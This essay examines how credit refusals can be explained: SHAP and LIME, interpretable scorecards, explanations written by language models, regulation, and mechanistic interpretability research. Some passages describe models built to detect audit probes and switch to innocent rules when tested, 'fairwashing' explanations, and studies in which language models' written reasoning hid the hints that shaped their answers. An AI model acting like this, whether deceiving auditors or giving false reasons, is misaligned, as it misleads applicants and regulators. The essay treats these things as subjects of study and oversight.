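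A firm can also build a model to deceive explanation tools such as SHAP and LIME, as Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 using German loan applications, among other data. These tools test a model on artificial applicants, many of whom look unlike any real person. The researchers trained a detector to recognise them. Their program judged real people by sex but switched to a harmless rule whenever it detected a test, so the explanations often gave an innocent factor as the reason. An outside auditor could catch this particular trick by changing only the sex on real applications and rerunning the program, provided the altered applications still looked real.

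Artificial applicants can mislead honest lenders as well. Mixing Ruiz's data with someone else's can produce a 20-year-old with a 15-year-old credit account. The model will score that person, but it was never trained on anyone like them, so the score may mean little. The Shapley procedure in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* does not check for such combinations across groups of inputs.

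An accurate description of a model may reveal little about the world that produced its data. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) trained a model on real US mortgage applications with race as an input. SHAP attributed 0.8 percentage points of the chance of denial directly to race. A causal analysis of the same data put the direct effect at 1.9 points, with another 6.1 points passing through factors such as debts and credit scores. SHAP attributed the influence of those factors to them separately and could not distinguish legitimate signs of risk from the effects of past inequality. SHAP is therefore a poor test for discrimination, though it can still be accurate about the model, which is what a refusal letter concerns.

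Researchers in Germany have argued more generally that people cannot learn from the most popular explanation methods whether the decisions about them were wrong, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026). Ruiz can learn from an attribution that missed payments raised her score, but only she knows that those payments aren't hers.

### The accuracy of models that need no such tools

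A lender could avoid most of these problems by using an inherently interpretable model, if that model predicted well enough. Studies usually compare models by AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

| Data | Logistic regression | Best complex model |
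|---|---|---|
| US credit bureau records (Blattner and colleagues) | 0.820 | 0.871 |
| 20,000 applications to a Southern European digital lender (Alcarva) | 0.734 | 0.792 |

The second row comes from Alcarva (2026), *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*. Gaps of five or six points are large for a lender, since a small improvement in ranking can prevent many bad loans. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) describes complex models' advantage over simple ones as big enough that lenders are unwilling to give it up.

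But plain logistic regression is a weak representative of interpretable models. In the US comparison it had only 44 inputs, so part of its disadvantage may come from having less data about each person. Other designs stay readable while capturing more complicated patterns. An additive model, for instance, can draw a separate curve for each input and sum the results, so that a second missed payment lowers the score more than the first, but by the same amount for everyone. Developers can also constrain a complex model so that more missed payments can never improve a score. This does not make the model fully interpretable, but it rules out some baffling reasons.

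Some evidence suggests that such designs close much of the gap. Companies in the FinRegLab study submitted six models of their own, including one with just 20 inputs that its makers designed to be easier to interpret. The researchers concealed which result belonged to which model, but the lowest of the six scored 0.844, so the 20-input model scored at least that. It was therefore clearly ahead of the logistic regression and at most 0.027 behind the best model. Its design is secret, however, so outsiders cannot judge how interpretable it was.

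An older public example dates from 2018, when the credit-scoring company FICO released data on about 10,000 applicants for home equity credit and challenged researchers to explain black-box models trained on it. Cynthia Rudin's team at Duke University instead built a transparent model that was about as accurate as the black boxes they tried. The data set had only 23 inputs, which FICO had already refined, so a complex model had little room to be more accurate. How much accuracy a lender loses by using an interpretable model probably depends on the data. The lender can measure the loss only by building a good interpretable model and comparing it with the complex one, though the comparison doesn't settle whether the loss is acceptable.

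### Explanations written by language models

Lenders can use a language model either to put another system's reasons into plain words or to read the application and make the decision.

In the first case, the lender calculates the reasons with a tool such as SHAP and has the language model write the letter. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* warns that these models write fluently whether or not the text matches the figures they were given, and that people may find a fluent but wrong explanation more persuasive than a clumsy but accurate one. A lender can limit this risk by checking the factors in each letter against those it gave the model.

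Arunkumar V tested a similar task with 20 language models, which had to explain denials under rules they could read in full. Depending on the model, 74 to 97 per cent of explanations gave a true reason. The models differed far more in how often the person could get approved by changing what the explanation mentioned, from 23 per cent of the time for the worst model to 99 per cent for the best. Leading models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 scored at least 92 per cent on denials with more than one reason, but did worse when four or more independent reasons applied.

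Checking an explanation matters as much as writing it. When Arunkumar V asked another language model whether the reasons were correct, it approved nearly every explanation. A strong model caught most of the failures when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. A lender could easily make the mistake of using the first question in its quality control.

A language model's explanation of its own decision is much harder to trust. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that the model produces this explanation in the same way as any other text, with no special access to how it reached the answer. Asking for reasons may also change the decision, and the model may give whatever reason the reader seems to want.

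In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning disclosed what had influenced their answers. They added hints to test questions, such as a note suggesting a particular answer, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and in that of DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent of the time. A lending model could similarly refuse Ruiz because of her neighbourhood and produce a convincing paragraph about missed payments.

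Those models are now old, and a later study was more encouraging. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) had other models predict how a language model would answer a question, with and without seeing the model's explanation of its answer to a similar question. The explanations improved the predictions for every model tested, and those from the best models corrected about a third of the predictors' mistakes. Among the leading companies' models, explanations from larger models were not clearly more helpful, and more reasoning brought little improvement.

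Self-explanations therefore contain information about how a model decides. But a third is too little for a duty that applies to every refusal, and explanations that help predict behaviour on average may still give the wrong reasons in Ruiz's letter. The lender would do better to ignore the model's account and test its behaviour. It could run the model a hundred times on her file with and without the missed payments, and compare how often it refuses her. Mechanistic interpretability, which studies a network's internal computations, may one day offer a more direct answer.

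### Which methods could meet the strict reading

On the strict reading, a lender may not use a model unless it can say accurately what counted against each person it refused.

| Method | Could it meet the strict reading? |
|---|---|
| Scorecard or other interpretable model | Yes, once the lender has chosen its comparison group |
| Shapley values for groups of inputs | Probably, if the lender calculates them exactly, compares with applicants near the pass mark and reruns the model to catch joint effects |
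| Counterfactuals | Yes as statements about the model, but one alone may leave out a principal reason |
| LIME, or SHAP with default settings | Only if tests on the lender's own model support it |
| A language model's account of its own decision | No |

For a model like the one that refused Ruiz, the second and third methods would work best together. The lender could sort the model's 600 inputs into a dozen possible reasons and rerun the model with every combination of those reasons set to the values of someone who barely passed. From those 4,096 results it could calculate the Shapley values and list every smallest set of changes that would have got her approved. If missed payments appeared in either list, her letter should mention them. To let an examiner repeat the calculation, the lender would have to keep the exact version of the model that made the decision, preferably for at least the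 25 months that Regulation B requires lenders to keep application records.

No regulator has endorsed this procedure, and it depends on sensible groups and realistic comparisons. But it would be one reasonable way to validate post-hoc explanations, which the CFPB's withdrawn circular required of lenders without specifying a method. The procedure suggests that the strict reading would prohibit fewer scoring models than lenders fear. That reading would mainly affect lenders that buy only a score and cannot rerun the model behind it, and those that rely on an explanation tool they have never tested.

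## Is the rule a good one?

The duty to give reasons is worth having mainly because it helps people correct wrong data about themselves. It does little to protect against biased models, which supervisors can catch more reliably by comparing results across many applicants. A ban on complex models would be harder to justify, although good interpretable models would make it less harmful than lenders suggest.

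The case for the rule rests on four premises:

1. People need reasons in order to contest decisions.
2. Firms that have to give reasons notice errors and bias in their own models.
3. Firms can bear the cost of complying.
4. No other safeguard does the same work.

The rule's defenders need only one of the first two premises, since either would give the rule a benefit, but they need both of the others.

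### Whether explanations help the people who receive them

The best evidence on the first premise comes from an online experiment reported in *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025). The FCA published this research note, but it gives only its authors' views. The researchers showed 8,860 UK adults five invented credit applications, each with the applicant's profile, the algorithm's decision and an explanation. Participants had to accept or challenge each decision, and earned money for correct answers.

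Two of the decisions were correct, and the other three were mistaken refusals. In one refusal, the algorithm's data included a debt collection account that the applicant had never had. In another, the algorithm relied entirely on one such account and ignored an income of £180,000. In the third, it failed to consider relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

Each participant received one of four kinds of explanation, chosen at random. The "data list" showed every fact available to the algorithm, where it came from and the average for past applicants, but not which facts mattered. The "factor list" showed only the facts the algorithm used, how important each was and whether it helped or hurt. A third explanation combined elements of both, and a fourth added the exact rule the algorithm had followed.

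| Share of participants who | Data list | Factor list | Combined | Combined, with exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged decisions correctly, all five cases | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Challenged the refusal based on wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Challenged the refusal based on one fact | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Challenged the refusal that ignored relevant facts | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Felt confident about challenging wrong decisions | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

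The last three columns show differences from the data list in percentage points. Almost everyone spotted the wrong data, whichever explanation they saw. But people who learned more about how the algorithm worked were worse at recognising bad logic and more confident that they could challenge it. Belton and colleagues suggest that these participants checked whether the algorithm had followed its logic and forgot to ask whether the logic made sense.

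This is fairly good news for Ruiz, whose problem closely resembles the false debt collection account, but worse news for an applicant whose data are correct and whose lender uses a poor model. A US refusal letter gives a short list of factors, and that applicant may read "length of residence" and assume the lender has a good reason for considering it.

Every participant in the experiment received some explanation, so the results can't show how much better any kind of explanation is than a bare refusal. The algorithm was a small decision tree, so even the data list was short. In a list of 600 facts, a person could easily miss the error the list was supposed to reveal. The two refusals with bad logic counted as "wrong" only because they conflicted with the researchers' own predictions, so a participant who thought a debt collection account should disqualify anyone was not obviously mistaken.

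The experiment gives little sign that explanations would encourage baseless complaints, which lenders might worry about. More than 90 per cent of participants in every group accepted the correct refusal.

The first premise therefore holds for errors of fact, which an applicant can recognise and often prove. To show that a model's logic is wrong, she needs evidence about other borrowers, which no letter will include.

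### Whether firms notice their own mistakes

The enforcement record gives little support to the hope behind the second premise, which is that a lender writing thousands of refusal letters will find out what its model counts against applicants. If "type of shop visited" keeps appearing among the principal reasons, for example, someone may ask whether the model has learned something silly. The car lenders that CFPB examiners reviewed had to give reasons for every refusal, but they did not check whether those reasons were accurate until the examiners told them to.

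Bias is harder to notice than error because the reasons for a biased model's decisions can look innocent. Alcarva measured bias on 20,000 loan applications by dividing a disadvantaged group's approval rate by that of other applicants, so a ratio of 1 would mean equal rates. The interpretable model scored 0.67 even though it did not use sensitive characteristics such as ethnicity, and the letters explaining its decisions could have shown no sign of bias.

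Explanations can also make a biased model look fair. Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues called this "fairwashing" in 2019 and showed how a firm could do it. Many simple sets of rules imitate a complex model about equally well, but each gives a different result from the model for a few people. A firm can search for a set whose different results remove much of the apparent bias, then present those rules as its explanation. The rules would match the model's decisions in most cases, so a casual check would not reveal the deception.

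In 2020, Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani tested whether misleading explanations could lead people to trust a model. They built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, then wrote explanations that cited correlated factors instead. People with a background in law were far more willing to trust the model after reading these explanations.

Both studies used simplified summaries of a whole model. A letter about one person is easier to check, since an examiner can change the fact it names and rerun the model. This can confirm that the fact mattered, but the examiner would still not know whether a postcode, for example, had counted because it predicts missed payments or because it stands in for race.

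NCRC, a US coalition that campaigns for fair access to credit, wants regulators to test how well explanations work for different demographic groups. This would address the risk that an explanation method is accurate on average but regularly gives the wrong reasons to a small minority of applicants.

The second premise is therefore weak on its own. Firms learn about their models by testing the reasons, and many will not do that unless a supervisor asks.

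### The cost to people with thin files

The main argument against the third premise is that strict rules would hurt people with too little credit history for a conventional score, whom lenders call "thin-file" applicants. International Banker's *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (2026) describes someone who has never had a loan or credit card but receives regular wages and pays rent and bills on time. A lender could summarise a year of that person's bank records as average income, how much it fluctuates, how often they overdraw the account and how much money they have left each month. It could then compare this combination with the records of earlier borrowers.

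A machine-learning model might also identify a self-employed borrower who earns unevenly but saves in good months and cuts spending in bad ones, while a conventional model might just give higher scores to people with fixed salaries.

In July 2026 Bowman said AI could help lenders extend credit to people who have poor or no credit history but enough cash flow to repay. She warned that unnecessary complexity or "prescriptive requirements" could limit the innovation that makes this possible, and that smaller banks may lack the resources of larger ones. She did not mention refusal letters or black-box models, but her argument applies to both. If the rule keeps a lender from using its best model, the lender will turn down some reliable borrowers, though it will be able to explain clearly why.

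However, the argument combines the use of new data, such as rent payments, with the use of a complex model to analyse them. The rule restricts only the use of complex models. A lender could add rent payments to an ordinary scorecard and explain every refusal. Complexity does have some value of its own. FinRegLab (2026) argues that machine learning predicts credit risk more accurately with or without new data, because it captures relationships that depend on context. The rule's drawback is whatever accuracy a lender would lose by choosing the best model it can explain.

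Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that this loss is often close to zero. When data come in meaningful categories, as credit records do, many different models tend to predict about equally well. She reasoned that people can probably read at least one of them. She also objected to relying on post-hoc explanations. An explanation that always matched the black box could replace it, so any explanation simpler than the black box must sometimes be wrong.

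Rudin proposed that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs as well. As a milder alternative, she suggested that firms selling black boxes should have to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

Rudin's claim is right often enough to put the burden of proof on lenders. Her team's transparent model matched black boxes on FICO's data, and in the FinRegLab study a model with 20 inputs came fairly close to the best one. But that gap could still matter to a large lender, and neither result shows how well such models handle the bank transactions of thin-file applicants, which are much messier than a credit file. The more a lender condenses those transactions into a few meaningful measures, the better Rudin's argument applies.

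Greater accuracy also does not guarantee wider access. In Alcarva's comparison, the neural network predicted repayment better than the interpretable model but left the disadvantaged group further behind: the group's approval ratio fell from 0.67 to 0.58. This does not refute Bowman, because the applicants in that group did not necessarily have thin files. PYMNTS reported that Barr warned about rent and employment records, which are among the data that are supposed to help people with thin files.

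Those people may also need reasons more than anyone else. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), a US advocacy group, argued in comments to Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee that specific reasons matter more when the data are unexpected. Most people can guess that missed loan payments count against them, but few would guess that a lender had penalised them for several small overdrafts in the same month.

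US lenders could keep much of the benefit of a complex model by using it only for approvals and leaving refusals to a scorecard. For a lender that owns its model, the remaining costs are mostly for computing and testing the reasons for decisions. Bowman's remark about resources suggests that the burden is heaviest for small lenders that buy scores from vendors. Regulators could reduce it by requiring vendors to supply tested reasons with each score.

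### Whether testing and audits could replace reasons

If the main worry is bias, supervisors could let lenders use any model and examine the results. Better Markets (2026), the group that criticised the OCC's framework, told the same committee Democrats that comparing outcomes between groups is often the only way to detect discrimination through proxies. Testing can also guide improvements that a lender could not find by reading refusal letters. Alcarva adjusted the models to reduce the disparity, and one method raised the approval ratio to 0.84 with an AUC of 0.765, still well above the interpretable model's 0.734.

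Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) make the most careful argument for this approach in *Unpacking the Black Box*. They model a regulator overseeing a lender with different goals. The lender's model is too complex for the regulator to understand fully, so the regulator sees only a summary of how the predictions vary with a few chosen facts.

The regulator has two options. It can allow only models simple enough to read completely, which gives it full control but sacrifices accuracy. Or it can allow any model and impose conditions on the summary. The lender then obeys the regulator on whatever the summary covers and pleases itself about the rest. When regulator and lender want different predictions for the same applicants, the second option is better for the regulator if:

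min E[(f_L − f_R − x₁′β)²] < min E[(f_R − x₂′β)²]

Here *f_L* is the prediction the lender would like to make about an applicant, and *f_R* is the one the regulator would prefer. The summary contains the facts *x₁*, and the simple model uses the facts *x₂*. On each side, the weights *β* are those that give the closest fit, and *E* is an average over applicants. The left side measures the disagreement that the summary misses, and the right side measures how badly a simple model reproduces the predictions the regulator wants.

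Restricting lenders to simple models is therefore worse when the disagreement is easy to summarise but predicting well takes a complex model. It can be better when the disagreement is large and hard to summarise, or when a simple model predicts nearly as well. If Rudin's claim is correct for a particular loan, the right side would be small.

The choice of facts in the summary matters a great deal. Suppose a lender's model uses only past defaults and whether an applicant can borrow against her home. People who can are safer borrowers in good times but riskier in a recession, and the regulator cares most about recessions. Past defaults might explain more of the model's average behaviour, so a general-purpose tool would report on those. The lender could then keep treating home-equity borrowing as a good sign. A targeted summary would report on home-equity borrowing, because that is where the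 lender and the regulator disagree.

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess tested the idea on about 300,000 US credit bureau files with 518 variables. In one exercise, the regulator wanted similar scores for minority and other applicants.

| Policy | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|
| Any model, without oversight | 4.5 points |
| Simple models only | About 3.5 points |
| Any model, with a general summary | 0.9 points |
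| Any model, with a targeted summary | Close to zero |

The simple model was also considerably worse at predicting repayment, so both the lender and the regulator preferred the complex model with a summary. This is good evidence against banning complex models to fight discrimination. But the simple model was a linear regression on a few variables, a weaker alternative than the designs Rudin recommends. The regulator also had the authority to dictate the summary, which is more than US bank supervisors claim in their current guidance.

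Most importantly, the summary goes to the regulator, so Ruiz would never see it. The other woman's missed payments would also barely change figures for 300,000 people. The model shows that regulators can police bias without readable models, but not that applicants can do without reasons.

Audits that wait to see who defaults are also weak because, as Blattner, Nelson and Spiess point out, the evidence arrives late and cannot easily separate a bad model from bad luck. If regulators fine lenders whose models performed badly, lenders may become too cautious for fear of being fined for bad luck. Regulators can compare approval rates between groups much sooner, but those comparisons have lost some of their legal force in the United States since the CFPB changed Regulation B. Consumer Reports' *The Consumer Finance AI Standard* notes that liability for disparate impact remains under the Fair Housing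 Act and some state laws, but those laws would not necessarily help someone refused a car loan.

The fourth premise therefore holds for errors in one person's file. For bias, testing does the job better than letters do.

### The opacity of human loan officers

Defenders of complex models often reply that people are black boxes too. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics hold algorithms to a standard of transparency that human decision-makers could not meet. A loan officer who turned Ruiz down might sincerely blame her recent move when he had reacted to her accent. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people often give confident but wrong accounts of what influenced them.

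The objection is right about people, but it weakens the case for the rule less than it seems to. US law already requires reasons when an employee refuses a loan, so a lender that replaces its staff with a model and wants to stop giving reasons is asking for an exemption. The objection is stronger in the EU, where the GDPR's right to an explanation depends largely on whether the decision was automated, so a person refused by an inscrutable manager may get less of an explanation than one refused by a computer.

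There are also good reasons to check a model more thoroughly than a loan officer. An examiner can rerun a model with one fact changed, but cannot rerun an officer's past decision. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess note that regulators can analyse algorithms more systematically than the people they replace. A flaw in a popular vendor's model may also affect the same applicant at several lenders, whereas one officer's prejudice affects only the applicants he handles.

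A stronger, more practical objection is that the rule could make models so troublesome that lenders return to human judgement, which might give applicants less consistent decisions and reasons that nobody could test. Regulators can avoid this by requiring employees' reasons to be just as accurate, even though regulators have weaker means of checking them. The Earnest settlement, in which staff allegedly picked false reasons from a menu, suggests that human decisions need this scrutiny.

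### Middle positions

Few participants in the debate want to ban every black-box model or to excuse lenders from explaining refusals. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues proposed the most developed compromise in their 2025 paper for the Bank for International Settlements. They would accept some loss of explainability in return for clearly better performance and extra safeguards.

Much depends on which model the firm's complex model has to outperform. In the FinRegLab study, the best complex model outperformed an ordinary logistic regression by much more than it outperformed the 20-input model, so a supervisor who accepted logistic regression as the comparison could approve black boxes that would fail against the 20-input model. Combining the proposal with Rudin's would solve this, because the lender would have to build a good interpretable model before claiming that none was adequate.

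The compromise suits decisions where the bank bears most of the risk, such as how much money to set aside for bad loans. It suits refusals less well, because the lender would gain the extra accuracy while the weaker explanation would harm Ruiz. Supervisors could still use the proposal for lending if they relaxed only the requirement to understand the whole model and kept the requirement to give each applicant accurate reasons.

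NCRC would let lenders use either an explainable model or a black box with a technique that accurately describes the reasons for its decisions. This is more sensible than a general ban on black boxes because it leaves the design to the lender and judges the lender on the accuracy of its explanations. But it also requires regulators to say how accurate those explanations must be, which they have avoided doing.

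In November 2026 Better Markets called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI and for independent audits of lending models, NJTODAY.NEWS reported. Evan LeFlore, who directs its AI work, questioned how a bank could call its processes credible if it couldn't explain why a model had refused someone. His colleague Phillip Basil said that a bank's board and senior managers are ultimately responsible for the risks of AI.

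This is the most convincing proposal because letters and audits catch different failures. But a guarantee does little if the lender can satisfy it with a plausible guess, so the auditors would need to test the reasons as well as the results. They could take a random sample of letters and rerun the model without the factors each letter named. If many small lenders share a model, one audit of the vendor could cover much of the work, and each lender would then only have to show that its own data and cut-offs had not changed the result.

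## Could the rule push frontier AI developers towards interpretability?

The duty to give reasons will probably do little to make frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, learn how their models work. Some lenders would pay for a language model that could explain its decisions, and Anthropic has advertised its research to such firms. But a lender can usually comply more cheaply by testing a model from the outside or by using a simpler model for the final decision. Developers also have stronger motives for the research, above all the safety of their models.

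For the rule to have this effect, five things would have to be true:

1. Firms that owe people reasons want models they can explain.
2. Their demand is large enough to matter to a frontier developer.
3. Contracts or laws pass that demand on to the developer.
4. Cheaper ways of complying fail.
5. The interpretability that results also makes AI safer.

If any of these is false, the rule may still help applicants, but it will not do much for AI safety.

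### Amodei's essay and Anthropic's sales pitch

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in an April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, that opacity is "literally a legal blocker" to using AI for some purposes, such as mortgage assessments, where the law requires explainable decisions. He said Anthropic would try to gain a commercial advantage by applying interpretability in industries that especially value explanations, and advised competitors who disliked this to invest in the research themselves. Most of the essay, however, is about the danger of building powerful AI that nobody understands.

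Amodei's remark about mortgages is too strong as a statement of US law. Regulation B requires lenders to give accurate reasons for a refusal, not to understand the model's internal workings, so a lender could not use a language model only if it had no accurate way to identify those reasons. Amodei may still have been right about how banks behave, since a cautious compliance department might reject a language model without working out exactly what the law allows.

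Others have repeated the idea for business readers. VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook* suggests that a financial firm could use interpretability to give the legally required explanation for a denied loan. Under the heading "Regulatory Readiness", Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding*, an undated information sheet for business customers, names financial services as an industry where firms will need to justify AI decisions. It claims that interpretability techniques "promise an audit trail" for a specific output.

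The sheet is the clearest sign that a frontier developer sees regulated firms as a market for interpretability. However, Anthropic acknowledges in it that the research is at an early stage, and marketing material does not show that any bank has chosen a model for its interpretability.

### The precedent of credit scoring

The best evidence for the argument comes from credit scoring. Once US lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit, the companies that sold them scores began to supply reason codes, because a score without them would have been much less useful to a lender. Each code stands for a short phrase, such as "balances too high compared with credit limits", that the lender can copy into its refusal letter.

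The duty later influenced the design of more complex models. In 2018 the credit bureau Equifax announced a neural network for credit scoring, which it had constrained to produce sensible reason codes. Researchers at Wells Fargo released free software for building interpretable models.

The GDPR also influenced research. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations with the regulation in mind. But the GDPR did not create the field of explainable AI. DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced a large programme in the field in 2016 because soldiers would need to know when to trust autonomous systems.

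Credit-scoring companies were unusually easy to influence. They sold mostly to lenders, nearly all of whom had to explain refusals, so the companies could not ignore that duty. A credit score also has only one purpose, so a vendor could redesign its model to produce usable reasons. A frontier developer sells the same model to programmers, students and hospitals, and cannot rebuild it around the needs of customers who must explain refusals.

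The vendors also had a much easier problem than frontier developers do. Equifax restricted what its network could learn, whereas frontier developers would have to find out what an unrestricted network has learned. The precedent is therefore good evidence that vendors will supply reasons when their customers need them, but weak evidence that developers will come to understand their models.

### How much lenders would pay

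A bank has commercial reasons to want an explanation from its vendor. The contributor to American Banker who criticised the April 2026 guidance on model risk noted that vendor contracts cap liability at 12 months of fees, while courts are holding the firm that uses the AI responsible. Since January 2026, insurers have also had standard wording to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. A bank that let a language model refuse loans might have to pay for the model's mistakes on its own.

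The legal pressure on lenders is weak. Authorities have penalised few firms for giving inaccurate reasons, and the OCC and its fellow supervisors left generative AI out of their guidance on model risk. Examiners may still ask how a bank tests and challenges a generative AI system, according to the American Banker piece, but the bank could answer by describing accuracy tests, limits on use and human review. Many firms also believe they already have the tools they need, judging by the survey by the Bank of England and the FCA.

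Even if every lender wanted a fully explainable language model, that demand would probably be a small part of a frontier developer's business. Banks mostly need general-purpose models to write software, search documents and answer customers, tasks that don't normally lead to a refusal letter. Loan decisions are also among the tasks where a language model adds least, because a credit file is mostly numbers and dates that a small specialised model can score almost instantly.

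Recruitment might create more demand for interpretability, since language models are well suited to reading CVs and Article 86 of the EU's AI Act would entitle many rejected candidates to an explanation. But employers, like lenders, can argue that the article does not yet apply to their systems.

### Developers' usage policies

Lenders could ask for explanations in their contracts, but developers have mainly used their own terms to make customers responsible for how they use the models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* sets "High-risk Use Case Requirements" for uses that pose an elevated risk of harm to individuals, rather than banning any industry outright. Anthropic explained in its 2025 *Usage policy update* that these requirements cover legal, financial and employment uses and include human oversight and telling people about the AI. They apply only when consumers see the model's output, and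 not to dealings between businesses.

ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a third-party summary, states that the current version of the policy took effect on 12 November 2026. According to the summary, Anthropic requires review by a qualified person, disclosure and independent safety controls for AI recommendations about credit, insurance, housing and employment, among other subjects. In an older version, Anthropic stated that the customer's business was responsible for the accuracy of what it told consumers.

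Other developers have taken a similar approach. In October 2025, OpenAI prohibited customers from automating high-stakes credit decisions without human review. Google's December 2024 policy required human supervision of automated decisions in finance that could harm people's rights.

If Ruiz's lender used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to recommend refusals, the lender might need to have an employee check the recommendation and to tell her that it had used AI. Neither condition would oblige Anthropic to tell the lender why Claude had recommended a refusal. The employee might have only Claude's own written explanation, which is unreliable evidence of what influenced the recommendation.

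Proper human review could also mean that the EU and UK rules on fully automated decisions no longer apply to the lender, though it would still have its other duties to give reasons. A developer that insists on human review may therefore weaken the legal demand for models whose decisions can be explained.

A large bank could try to negotiate better terms, such as a tested method for finding the model's reasons or access to the model's internal activity. But a developer with many other customers can refuse, and the bank may then decide that a simpler model is good enough.

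### The EU's duties on general-purpose models

The EU can put pressure on developers without relying on their customers. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation. They must also give firms that build on their models enough information to understand what the models can and cannot do and to meet their own legal obligations. Providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks to society and report serious incidents.

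These duties require very little knowledge of a model's internal workings. The documentation includes the model's architecture, number of parameters, training methods and suitable uses. A developer can supply all of this without being able to explain why the model gave any particular answer.

The voluntary code of practice that accompanies these duties, published in July 2025, is similar. Its safety and security chapter mostly concerns what a model can do, how it behaves in tests and which safeguards surround it. Developers may use interpretability in their evaluations, but the code does not commit them to explaining individual outputs.

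Under the Act, a firm that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one counts as the provider of the high-risk system. If Ruiz's lender used an ordinary chatbot to assess creditworthiness, for example, the lender itself would have to make that system transparent. The chatbot's developer would have to cooperate and share information, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

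A single line in a usage policy could therefore remove the most direct legal link between an applicant's right to an explanation and the developer's research. The EU has postponed this part of the Act too.

### Cheaper ways to comply

A lender can avoid most of the difficulty by not using the language model to make the decision. Ruiz might upload her payslips and bank statements, and a language model would extract her income, the date of her move and any missed payments. A scorecard would then decide, so the lender could state its reasons accurately. Even if the language model had misread a statement, the letter would correctly list what the lender had scored, and Ruiz could notice the mistake.

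This works less well if the language model does more than copy facts. It might read the statements and give Ruiz 3 out of 10 for "financial discipline". The scorecard would correctly show the low rating as a reason for refusal, but neither Ruiz nor the lender would know where the rating came from, and "financial discipline" would probably be too vague a reason under US law. The lender could prevent this by letting the model extract only facts that a person could check against the documents, but it would lose some of the benefit of a model that can interpret a messy financial history.

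If the lender does let a language model decide, it can test the model from the outside by rerunning it with and without each fact. Testing a dozen possible reasons with a hundred runs each, plus a hundred runs on the original file, would take 1,300 runs. That would cost much more than rerunning an ordinary scoring model, and it can be hard to remove a fact cleanly from a long document. But the lender would learn which facts had counted against Ruiz, which is what the law requires.

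A lender's cheapest option is to send a plausible letter without checking it. This may well break the law, but there has been little enforcement, so the lender probably won't get caught. As long as nobody checks whether the reasons are accurate, a developer whose model writes convincing explanations can compete with one whose model gives accurate ones. The rule would create more demand for real interpretability if regulators routinely checked letters against the models behind them.

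### What researchers can see inside a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through many layers of calculation. Those layers contain simple units called neurons. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability say a neuron "fires" when it responds strongly.

In early language models, most neurons seemed to respond to a mix of unrelated things. Researchers therefore trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the mix into cleaner concepts known as features. In his 2025 essay, Amodei reported that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

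Researchers also traced how features activate one another in chains called circuits. When they asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activated one for Texas, which combined with the feature for "capital" to produce the answer, Austin.

In 2026 several groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too soon. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and traced circuits directly on neurons.

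The boldest claims came in October in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata studied the open model Qwen3-32B and counted each neuron's positive and negative responses separately. About 90 per cent had one main job and another 7 per cent had two related jobs, while researchers did not yet understand 2 to 4 per cent. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as a single job.

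Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested a similar model more systematically in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron responses in the parts of the network they studied, and the model's error in predicting text rose by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents then wrote a short description of what each neuron did. Using these descriptions, another model could tell passages that made a neuron fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This is encouraging, but telling a relevant passage from random text is easier than telling it from a similar passage. They also found some neurons that do mix unrelated things.

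*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic in November, reports supporting results. Shone and Dunlap examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. In at most about 1 per cent of sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

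Larger models may still be harder to explain. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by the pseudonymous researchers inneratom-ai, measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about 20 times as many per token as the smallest. So even a researcher who understood every neuron involved in a decision could face a much longer explanation for the largest model than for the smallest.

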